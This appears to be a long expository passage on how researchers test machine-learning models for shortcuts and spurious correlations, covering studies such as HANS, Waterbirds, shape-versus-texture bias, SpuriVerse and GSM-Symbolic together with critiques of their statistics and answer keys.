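Training on edited pairs might remove the shortcuts they expose. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton tried this in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020). They paid people online to flip the verdicts of film reviews while changing as little else as possible. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both sets did well on both.

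That result is weaker than it sounds, because the same kind of editor made both the training edits and the test edits. Joshi and He, in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2022), found that training on such edits has limited benefit on data from other sources. Editors tend to make the same few kinds of change. If they nearly always flip a review's sentiment by replacing its adjectives, the model will learn to rely on adjectives and neglect other good evidence, such as a remark that half the audience left early. Training on these edits can even strengthen some existing spurious correlations.

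### Removing part of the input

Deletion differs from other changes because it should leave no way to work out the answer. A model that still does well must be getting its answers from whatever is left.

The standard case is natural language inference, the task that McCoy and colleagues set their 100 copies of BERT. The model receives a *premise* and a *hypothesis* and must classify the premise as implying the hypothesis, contradicting it or doing neither ("neutral"). A *hypothesis-only baseline* is a model that researchers train and test on the hypotheses alone. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) trained several on the MNLI dataset. The best scored 61.66%, compared with 35.4% for always giving the most common answer. Earlier studies had traced such results to the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses.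 In one dataset, words such as "no", "sleeping" and "cat" often appeared in hypotheses that contradicted their premises.

This baseline reveals a spurious correlation in the dataset, but a model trained on both sentences may not use it. Elazar and colleagues point out that deleting the premise from that model's input would give an ambiguous result. The model was never trained on inputs without a premise, so an odd answer might reflect only the unfamiliar input.

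They replaced each premise with one from another example in the dataset, instead of deleting it. The hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around" might get the premise "The dog barked". Two unrelated sentences should normally get the answer "neutral", so they took the cases where the model had originally given some other answer and tried five random premises for each. They call the share of these trials in which the answer changed *attentiveness*. They also checked fifty cases per dataset by hand, and the expected answer was correct in at least 92% of them. They dropped one further dataset where it was correct only 70% of the time.

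On RTE, a small inference dataset where the hypothesis alone did little to predict the answer, the trained models changed their answers in 97% to 100% of cases. On MNLI the range was 46.9% to 81.8%, so these models often kept an answer that no longer had any support. But a strong correlation in the data did not always lead models to keep unsupported answers. In reading comprehension, models trained on only part of the input beat the simple baseline by 32 to 71 points, but the full models still changed their answers more than 95% of the time.

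The same work tested a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that is now several generations old. With no worked examples in its prompt, the model changed its answer on MNLI 92.9% of the time. With nine examples, it did so only 62.0% of the time, although its ordinary accuracy was higher. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised parts of the dataset, but that alone wouldn't explain why it did so much better on this test without the examples.

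A model can score high on attentiveness just by relying on shared words. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so such a model would correctly switch to "neutral", but it would fail the doctor-and-lawyer swaps. Elazar and colleagues tried to improve attentiveness by adding mismatched pairs, labelled "neutral", to the training data. One model's attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, with no change in its ordinary accuracy. It may have learned to read the premise, or it may have learned only to recognise when two sentences are on unrelated subjects.

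### The dispute over Centaur

Deletion tests are also central to a recent argument about Centaur, a model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. Marcel Binz and colleagues, who presented it in *Nature* in 2025, built Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than models that psychologists had designed for the individual tasks.

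Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, reported that it could beat those specialised models even without a description of the task. They attributed much of its advantage to patterns in the sequence of a participant's choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and altered the input in three ways:

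- They deleted the instructions and kept the record of what the participant saw and did.
- They deleted everything except the choices, leaving only a string of key presses.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever the rest of the text contained.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when it was given only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives the misleading instruction as "Please choose option A", which is not the study's wording.

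The results support less than that. In one of the tasks, participants decide whether to plant trees. With the instructions deleted, the record still describes each tree, the key the participant pressed and the points that followed, so it contains most of what the instructions would explain. Liu and Ding recognised this, which is why they added the misleading order. But they scored Centaur on how well it predicted the choices of people who had never received that order. Once the record shows a participant pressing some other key, the best prediction is that the participant will continue to ignore the order. A model that understood the order perfectly could therefore give the same answers as one that failed to process it, so the test does not discriminate between them.

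The string of key presses is better evidence. Patterns in how people repeat or alternate their choices were enough for Centaur to beat the specialised models on two tasks. Even so, Centaur did significantly worse under every alteration than with the full text, so it was using some of the deleted material. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute made a similar point, telling Live Science that four tasks don't refute the wider programme but do shift the burden of proof. Centaur's developers had not responded to Live Science about the criticism by the time it published.

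A larger test of the same idea came in August 2026. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on Centaur's data and removed information from the input in stages, across 27 experiments. They measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = (ln k − L_altered) / (ln k − L_full)

Here k is the number of options, and L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the participant's choice. A lower L is better, and guessing uniformly gives L = ln k. R is 1 when L is 0, and 0 when the model does only as well as uniform guessing.

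Without the instructions, R was 0.84. Oh and Gobet then kept the layout of the record but replaced its content with phrases such as "some points" and "a shape", and R fell to −0.12. When little but the choices remained, R was −0.26. Deleting the instructions therefore reduced performance only slightly in these models, as Liu and Ding had found in Centaur. Choice history alone was enough on the two tasks of this kind that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average across the 27.

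A model that had only lost information could still guess evenly and score 0. A negative score means that it put high probabilities on the wrong choices, which suggests that the unfamiliar text misled it. Elazar and colleagues saw the same ambiguity between lost information and unfamiliar input in plain deletion. The experiment is good evidence that these models depend on what participants saw and were told, but poor evidence about how much information the choice history contains. Measuring that would require training a model on the histories alone.

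Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials in two experiments. In the first, participants picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects, so order should not matter, and the models' predictions barely changed. In the second, participants chose between sooner and later rewards, and the predictions did change, as they should, because each offer depended on the previous answer. A model that ignored all earlier trials would have matched only the first result, and a model that reacted to any reordering would have matched only the second. However, the real procedure could never have produced the second experiment's shuffled sequences, so there are no correct answers for them, and the test can show that a prediction changed but not whether it changed correctly.

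## Tests that set a surface cue against the real one

A shortcut goes unnoticed in ordinary data because it usually gives the right answer. A *cue-conflict test* uses inputs where a surface feature points to one answer and the structure points to another. In Coloured MNIST, most test digits have the colour that usually went with the other label in training. Researchers have run a similar test on agents that play the video game CoinRun by moving the coin, which had always been at the end of the level during training.

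The most direct way to test whether a model uses the surface cue or the real one is to choose inputs on which the two suggest different answers. With two possible answers, a score near zero suggests that the model uses the surface cue, but a score of 45% could come from guessing or from a mixture of the two rules. With more than two possible answers, the tester can also count how often the model gives an answer that neither cue suggests.

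### Three rules of thumb about sentences

The doctor-and-lawyer swaps that tripped up many of the 100 copies of BERT come from a test set called HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen presented in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They suspected that models trained on the MNLI dataset were judging whether one sentence follows from another by one of three heuristics:

- *Lexical overlap*: the second sentence follows if all its words appear in the first. The swaps break this rule.
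- *Subsequence*: it follows if it is an unbroken run of words from the first. This fails for "the doctor near the actor danced" and "the actor danced".
- *Constituent*: it follows if it is a complete grammatical unit of the first. This fails for "if the artist slept, the actor ran" and "the artist slept".

The training data seldom contradicted these rules. Among MNLI pairs with complete word overlap, the second sentence followed from the first in 2,158 and did not in 261, so the overlap rule is right for 89% of them.

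HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from 30 patterns. In every pair, all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, but the second follows from the first in only half of them. A model that relied on word overlap would therefore answer "follows" every time. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested BERT and three older models. All four got nearly everything right on the half where the heuristics work, but in most cases they scored below 10% on the other half, far below chance.

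A model that answered "follows" to everything would get the same scores on HANS. The models' good results on ordinary MNLI data rule out that they were doing this, because "follows" is the wrong answer for about two thirds of those pairs.

The three heuristics are nested, which helps identify the one a model is using. Every grammatical unit is a run of words, and every run of words overlaps with the sentence it came from. The constituent rule alone would not cause a model to fail the swaps, while lexical overlap would cause it to fail all three kinds of pair. Scores rose sharply when the researchers added pairs like those in HANS to the training data. So the models could learn the distinction, and their failure had a lot to do with how rarely the MNLI examples had required it.

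### Scoring the group where the cue is wrong

HANS consists entirely of pairs that the testers wrote to expose one family of shortcuts. Another way to set up the conflict is to control the training data as well. For the Waterbirds dataset, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water. They matched the background to the type of bird in 95% of the training images:

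| Bird | Background | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 |
| Landbird | Water | 184 |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 |

A rule based only on the background would classify 4,555 of these 4,795 images correctly, and its average accuracy would be 95% on test images with the same mix.

Researchers therefore score models on this dataset by *worst-group accuracy*. They sort the test images into groups, each with one label y and one background e, work out the accuracy within each group, and report the lowest:

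worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of P(f(x) = y | x is in g).

The background rule scores 0% by this measure, since it gets every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong.

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) compares several ways of training the same kind of network on Waterbirds. All of them start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs.

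| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 91.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 93.4% |
| Retraining the last layer | 92.3% | 93.3% |
| Generated backgrounds | 92.5% | 95.4% |

With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst group is about 21 points below the average. But it is still 70.8%, far above zero, so the network was using the bird as well as the background.

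Some of that gap may arise because waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training images. Even a network that ignored the background might recognise them less reliably than landbirds. Comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water would isolate the effect of the background.

Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimisation) is the method that Sagawa and colleagues proposed. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, over all images. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

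minimise over f: max over groups g of (average loss of f in g).

The training program keeps a weight for each group and multiplies it by exp(ηL) at each step, where L is the group's current loss and η is a small constant. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1, so the groups with the highest losses count for more and more. The method requires a background label for every training image, so someone must already have identified the background as the problem.

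In their own method, Yadav and colleagues cut out each bird, use an image generator to paint four new backgrounds around it, and train the network to represent the versions similarly before applying Group DRO. This method reaches 92.5%, compared with 92.3% for retraining the last layer. Results vary too much between runs for that difference to show that one method is better.

The last layer of such a network takes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers compute. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson kept the earlier layers as ordinary training had left them and retrained only the last layer, using images where the groups were balanced. This raised worst-group accuracy above 90%, so the features must already have contained most of the information needed to tell the birds apart. The network had scored poorly on landbirds over water and waterbirds over land because its original last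 layer gave too much weight to the background, not because it could not recognise the birds.

### Shape against texture

The same confusion between preference and ability runs through a long argument about how networks recognise objects. It began with images that combine the shape of one thing with the surface of another. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 of them with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the texture of another. The best known shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. (CNN is short for convolutional neural network.)

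They showed the images to people and to networks, which had to choose among 16 categories, and calculated a *shape bias*:

shape bias = s / (s + t),

where s is the number of images classified by shape and t the number classified by texture. Answers that matched neither cue did not count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used network, had one of 22.1%, so when it named either of the two objects it usually named the one that had supplied the texture. After training on repainted photographs, in which texture no longer went with the category, the same network had a shape bias of 81%.

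In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker and colleagues tested networks on images that filled the silhouette of one object with the texture of another. They concluded that networks can register local features, such as short stretches of edge, but have little sensitivity to how those features fit together as a whole.

These images fit poorly with the premise that the right answer is known, because the structure of the task doesn't determine what a cat with elephant skin is. Fur is good evidence of a cat, whereas word overlap is no reason to think that the doctor visited the lawyer rather than the other way round. The researchers could only compare the networks with people, so the test measures whether a network weighs shape and texture as people do.

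Shape bias also doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue, because it is a ratio. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) used computer models of objects to produce 120,000 images with substituted textures. When the outer contour was the only information about shape, five leading networks classified objects correctly by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%. That gives a shape bias of 56%, a slight preference for shape. A nearly useless network that got 5% right by shape and 4% by texture would have almost the same shape bias.

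In the same study, people classified 87% of objects correctly by shape and 56% by texture. Their task was easier in one respect, because the experimenters told them which cue to use. But their 87% exceeds the networks' accuracy on both cues combined, so the instructions cannot explain the whole difference. On these images, the networks were worse than people at recognising texture as well as shape, despite being described as "texture-biased".

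### Taking cues away one at a time

A tester can measure reliance on a feature without forcing a choice between cues by suppressing that feature and seeing how far accuracy falls. Turning a picture grey, for example, removes its colour. Burgert and colleagues used this method to test shape, texture and colour in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), whose title contradicts that of the 2019 paper. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning small contours and parts, and that newer designs and training methods reduce this reliance.

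The cue that networks relied on also varied with the type of image they were trained on. Networks trained on ordinary photographs relied most on shape, those trained on medical images relied most on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. This is consistent with networks learning whatever cues are useful in their data, and it counts against the view that convolutional networks have a built-in bias towards texture.

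The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Style transfer preserves the cat's outline but repaints everything inside it, which disturbs the small edges around the eyes and ears. A network that relied on those edges would lose much of its evidence for "cat", while the elephant's wrinkles would add small edges, so the network would appear to rely on texture. Baker and colleagues' networks, which responded to local edges but not to their overall arrangement, also fit this account.

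Suppression tests have a weakness too, because they can miss a network's reliance on a cue when another cue can replace it. Suppose a network can recognise cats from fur alone or from outline alone. Removing either cue would hardly lower its accuracy, yet it might still follow the fur whenever the two disagreed. The network could therefore score well on a suppression test, which shows which cues it can do without, but badly on a cue-conflict test, which shows which cue it follows when they disagree.

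The 2019 result still supports the claim that when the texture of one object covered the outline of another, those networks mostly classified the image by its texture and people classified it by its outline. It does not establish that the networks mainly use texture on ordinary photographs, and applying it to newer networks requires testing them.

A third design avoids both the forced choice and the missing cue. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses pairs of images made from the same small pieces, arranged to depict a different object in each image. As with consistency on contrast pairs, a network gets credit only if it recognises both objects, which it cannot do if it ignores the arrangement. As a check, the researchers tested BagNet, which processes only small patches of an image at a time, and it scored at chance.

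Networks' scores on this test varied widely, and higher-scoring networks also did better on other tests that depend on shape, including some with added noise or misleading backgrounds. The researchers conclude that it is a mistake to make shape and texture compete, since a good vision system needs both.

### Can networks recognise an outline at all?

The largest recent comparison, published in iScience in September 2026, tested over 200 networks against people. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, an article by the German news agency dpa-AFX, some images were solid black silhouettes, some showed only a texture such as fur, and some were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept its internal details but destroyed its outline.

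No network matched the human pattern across all the conditions, and networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the overall outline alone. Networks trained on images together with text generally came closer to people, which agrees with Burgert and colleagues, but they lost this advantage when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or presented it on its own.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of objects and animals with small crosses. People still named the animals easily, but most networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "chain mail" or "nematode". This result is striking, but it is weaker evidence than the results on plain silhouettes. All three answers are ImageNet categories, and "chain mail" describes a surface covered in small crosses reasonably well. A network might detect an animal's outline and still label the crosses.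 A black silhouette has no surface pattern to label instead, so a failure there is better evidence that the network cannot use the outline.

The gap that Kato and colleagues measured could still come from a lack of practice. People see shadows, road signs and paper cut-outs all their lives, whereas a network trained on photographs may have seen very few silhouettes. Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) studied a related skill, recognising objects from disconnected fragments of their contours. People do better when the fragments point along the contour. Networks that shared this tendency did better at the task, and the tendency was stronger in networks trained on more data. Training networks to join up contours also gave them a high shape bias. This suggests that networks can learn at least part of the skill, and that the gap need not be permanent.

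### Collecting cues that mislead current models

All these tests start from a cue that the researchers already suspected. Identifying such cues in advance is harder with vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, because their web training data is too large to search for every spurious correlation. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore started from the models' mistakes and worked back to the cues behind them.

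OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, taken from existing tests, and got 11,225 wrong. When asked which of these errors a spurious correlation could explain, it picked out 1,717, and human reviewers agreed on 194. In one example, someone is holding an umbrella in visible sunshine, and the umbrella may lead a model to say that the weather is rainy.

To check each suspected cue, the researchers had an image generator make ten pictures that contained it and ten that did not, all with the same correct answer. They kept a case if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the pictures with the cue. The 124 remaining cases make up the SpuriVerse test. They include a person walking with ski poles but not skiing, and a person near a lake who is not wet.

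Some of the 124 cues may have passed the filter by chance and have no effect on the models, though the human reviewers found all of them plausible. If a model got half the pictures right whether or not they contained the cue, a gap of 30 points in the expected direction would still appear by chance about 13% of the time. With three such models making independent errors, at least one would show such a gap about 35% of the time.

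On the original photographs, all 15 models scored below the 40.7% that guessing would achieve. The best two, versions of Llama and Qwen, reached 37.9%, and GPT-4o scored 15.3%. On a random sample of other questions from the same sources, the 15 models scored between 64% and 85%.

GPT-4o scored low because the researchers kept only questions it had got wrong, a problem Gardner and colleagues had avoided with their contrast sets. The other models' scores are more informative, because scoring below chance means that they too were drawn to wrong answers. But some of those questions may just be hard or have a faulty answer key. On the generated pictures, which are a somewhat fairer test, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 51.5%. All these models are well behind the current ones, so the scores are little evidence of how often today's systems are misled by the same cues.

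The failure again came partly from which cue the model relied on. When the researchers warned GPT-4o that the image might contain misleading features and told it to describe them first, its score on the original photographs rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. Asking it only to reason step by step raised the score to 25.0%.

Yang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning two models on one set of spurious correlations. They tested the models on other correlations, so a model could not succeed just by learning that umbrellas are unreliable cues. The table shows accuracy on the held-out misleading photographs and on ordinary ones.

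| Fine-tuning images | Llama, misleading | Llama, ordinary | Qwen, misleading | Qwen, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Generated, with misleading cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Both kinds | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Fine-tuning on misleading images roughly doubled accuracy on misleading photographs, although each test set contained only about 25 of them. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of resisting distraction and attending to the whole scene, and that they did worse on ordinary images because they had partly relied on shortcuts there.

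The fine-tuned models may instead have learned to reject the obvious answer, since the most prominent cue suggests a wrong answer in every misleading image. A chance score of 40.7% is what one would expect if about five eighths of the questions had two options and the rest had four. On such a mixture, a model that always rejected the obvious answer and guessed among the others would score about 75%, close to what the fine-tuned models achieved.

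A model that always rejected the obvious answer would do badly on ordinary images. Before fine-tuning, Llama's preferred answer was right on 73.4% of them, so rejecting that answer every time would have scored at most 26.6%. After fine-tuning, Llama scored 56.8%. The fine-tuned models must therefore have learned something more selective, but they may also have become too likely to reject obvious answers. Testing them on matched pictures with and without the misleading cue would help to separate the two effects, because a model that rejects obvious answers too often would get more of the pictures without the cue wrong.

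## Families of problems generated from one template

Writing contrast sets by hand is slow. When the answer to a problem follows from a formula, a program can write the variants instead. A *symbolic template* is a problem with slots for names and numbers, together with a formula for the answer. By filling the slots with different values, the program can generate thousands of variants from one template and compute the correct answer to each.

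### How a template works

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, reproduce a template about cooking. Lightly reworded, it goes:

[Name] peels *p* [food] a minute and sautés *b* of them in *t* minutes. How long does she need to peel and sauté *n* [food]?

Each slot has a list of allowed values. The names are all women's names, because the question says "she", and the foods include shrimps, onions and clams. The peeling rate p runs from 4 to 15, the batch size b from 20 to 50 in steps of 5, the time t from 5 to 20, and the total n from 60 to 200 in steps of 10. Two side conditions apply: both p and b must divide n exactly. The answer, in minutes, is

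n/p + (n/b) × t,

which is the peeling time plus the number of batches multiplied by the time per batch.

Suppose Sophia peels 5 shrimp a minute, sautés 20 in 6 minutes and has 60 to peel and sauté. She needs 60/5 + (60/20) × 6 = 12 + 18 = 30 minutes. If Claire peels 8 onions a minute, sautés 50 in 17 minutes and has 200 to peel and sauté, she needs 200/8 + (200/50) × 17 = 25 + 68 = 93 minutes.

The side conditions ensure that the template's formula gives the correct answer to each problem. With 200 onions and batches of 45, the formula would give 4.44 batches, but a cook would have to heat the pan five times. The conditions reduce the possible combinations of numbers from 20,160 to 2,096, which is still far more than anyone would write by hand.

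Two variants that differ only in the name or the food are an invariance pair. The numbers are not surface features, because changing them changes the answer. The formula stays the same, so a model that has learned the structure should change its answer as the formula requires. But the assumption that variants are equally difficult can fail even when they share a formula. Claire's problem requires 4 × 17 and 25 + 68, which are harder calculations than Sophia's 3 × 6 and 12 + 18.

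### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind starts from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems. Because the collection is public, its questions may have ended up in models' training data (*contamination*), so a high score may partly reflect memory.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the test questions into templates and generated 50 variants from each, making 50 test sets, each containing one variant of every template. They tested 25 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and put eight worked examples in every prompt. To check the answer key, they confirmed that each template gave the right answer with the original numbers, reviewed ten variants per template by hand, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

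The paper reports that for 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the 50 variant scores. The gap between the original score and the average variant score was 7.9 points for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 5.9 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and 0.1 for GPT-4o. Changing only the names had less effect than changing only the numbers.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made versions with more or fewer clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute, dropping to $0.50 after 10 minutes, so a 60-minute call costs $31. Without the price drop, it costs $36. With a further drop to $0.30 after 25 minutes, it costs $24, and if bills over $10 also get a 25% discount, it costs $18. Another version adds an irrelevant clause that contains a number. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

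| Model | Original 100 questions | Variants | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

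Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that current language models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate steps from their training data.

The versions with added clauses are poor evidence of whether a model has learned structure or surface features. Each clause changes the formula, so a lower score may only mean that longer problems are harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps grew, but they note that one clause can add more than one step. The accuracy of o1-preview hardly declined.

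In the published results, five basic models each have the same average variant score and spread as the version tuned to follow instructions. In two of these pairs, the scores on the original questions differ by 13 points or more. Two different models are unlikely to match to the decimal over 5,000 questions, so some of these entries are probably copies.

### What the spread between sets means

Mirzadeh and colleagues stress that scores varied between sets that differed only in names and numbers. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores across the 50 sets were more than 12 points apart.

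The size of this spread shows how consistently a model handles each template. Let p_i be the share of template i's variants that the model gets right. If the program draws the variants at random, the variance of the number of correct answers in a set of 100 is

Σ p_i(1 − p_i).

The variance is zero if the model gets all variants of some templates right and all variants of the others wrong. For a given average score, it is largest if every template has the same p_i. Gemma 2 9B's scores had a standard deviation of 2.99, so the variance was 8.9 and the average of p_i(1 − p_i) was 0.089. The chance that the model gets one of two random variants of the same template right and the other wrong is twice that average, or about 18%. It would be 33% if all the templates had the same p_i. For GPT-4o, the chance is about 7%, and the maximum is nearly 10%.

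A range of 12 points is therefore roughly what one would expect from 50 draws with a standard deviation of 3. In reply to critics who made a similar point, Mirzadeh and colleagues say that a solver who understood a question would get every variant right, so its scores should hardly vary. That argument is fair when only the names change, but when the numbers change too, some of the inconsistency may come from arithmetic slips. In one check, Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of the calculations it wrote out right on GSM8K questions and 98.3% on the variants. If a problem takes four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but the actual gap was 7.9.

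### Why 50 variants are not 50 observations

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 variant scores differed from the original score, and treated the original score as exact. For Gemma 2 9B, the average of the 50 variant scores is accurate to about 0.4 points, so even a one-point drop from the original looks statistically significant in their test. But the original score comes from a single set of 100 questions and could easily be 3 points higher or lower by luck.

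Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected to this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) and proposed a test that allows for chance in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under that test, but they disagree with its assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment with a method that tracks which answers come from the same template. A model that can't work with rates will fail nearly all 50 variants of the cooking problem, but those failures all come from the same weakness. Extra variants give a better estimate of the model's performance on that template, but they don't add new templates, and there is still only one original question to compare them with.

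A *mixed model* handles this by giving each template its own level of difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + d × V + u_j.

V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The random effect u_j represents how much easier or harder template j is than average, and d is the effect of being a variant after accounting for these differences in difficulty. To estimate the uncertainty in d, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random from the 100, with repeats allowed, keeping each template's original and all 50 variants together, and recalculated d. They did this 2,000 times for each language model.

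Of the 20 open-weight models tested (models whose parameters anyone can download), 8 showed a significant change. This count is not corrected for running 20 tests, about one of which would be significant by chance if no model had really changed.

They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. At some sizes, the share of numbers up to that size differs by 12 percentage points between the two. Mirzadeh and colleagues had thought the difference unimportant. To allow for it, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a score:

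γ = the sum of log₁₀(n) over the whole numbers n written as digits in the question.

γ is 4.6 for Sophia's problem and 6.1 for Claire's. Adding γ to the mixed model made the difference between originals and variants non-significant in four of the eight cases. Part of the apparent failure to generalise may therefore be due to originals and variants differing in difficulty.

Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight models worked examples in four other formats, two of which asked for a short computer program instead of a written solution. Five of the eight no longer showed a significant change in any of the new formats. Some of that was to be expected, because the researchers retested only models that had shown a change. They found a better explanation than patterns learned in training for all but two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B.

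These results weaken the original claim, but they don't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. If luck can shift the original score by 3 points, a study with 100 originals will usually miss a true drop of 2 or 3 points. In the four cases where the change lost significance, the drop may also still be there but be harder to measure with γ in the calculation.

The re-evaluation left out the four OpenAI models, the longer problems and the problems with irrelevant clauses. A rough check using the published scores, with the original questions treated as one more set of 100, shows no convincing difference between originals and variants for any of the four models. GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview each scored 3.3 points higher on the originals than on the average variant set, or 1.6 and 1.8 standard deviations respectively. GPT-4o's scores were almost equal, and o1-mini did slightly better on the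 variants.

### Adding a clause that should not matter

Adding irrelevant clauses produced much larger drops, which chance can't explain. Phi-3-mini fell from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0%. The study's often-quoted figure of 65% refers only to this version, not to the one that changes names and numbers.

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The correct total is 190, because the small kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

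The doubtful premise here is that the correct answers are known. A reader might reasonably guess that the problem mentions the small kiwis because they should be left out of the count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the models were making this guess. Apple, where Mirzadeh and most of his colleagues worked, never released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, to write new ones, of which 945 were usable. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as badly on these as the models of 2024 had done on Apple's.

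GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the added clauses as truly irrelevant. On the problems with those clauses, accuracy was at most 2 points lower than without them, and no drop was distinguishable from zero.

Some of the rejected clauses clearly change the answer. In one, officials reclassify three of a player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which lowers his total. A language model wrote these clauses under instructions to keep the answer the same, so the replication is good evidence that generating variants this way produces a faulty answer key.

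The filtered result is weaker evidence about the original drop. The filter may have removed the tempting clauses along with the ambiguous ones. One clause that passed says that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls, and hardly anyone would want to subtract those four. A model that uses every number that seems relevant could still ignore that clause, so the filtered problems may not distinguish it from a model that understands the question. The judge was also a language model. If it tends to mistake irrelevant numbers for relevant ones, as the tested models may do, it will have removed the problems most likely to expose that mistake. A second judge, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero, which partly answers this concern.

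Two findings from 2024 don't fit the idea that the models' wrong answers came from reasonable readings of the problems. One problem asks what Liam should pay now, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview took 10% off today's prices, which no sensible reading supports. Mirzadeh and colleagues also put eight worked examples in the prompt, each containing an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. If the errors came only from ambiguity about whether to use such clauses, these examples should have removed it. But Llama 3 8B did no better than before, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. Both models are small, so their results are weak evidence about why GPT-4o failed.

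In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) added irrelevant sentences to the same 100 original problems and used a language model to check that the additions were irrelevant. The second column below gives the share of correct answers, with more weight on problems whose text changed more.

| Model | Original problems | With irrelevant sentences |
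|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Only GPT-4o-mini did clearly worse. The weakest of the four, Phi-4-mini, was unaffected, so overall ability doesn't explain who was distracted.

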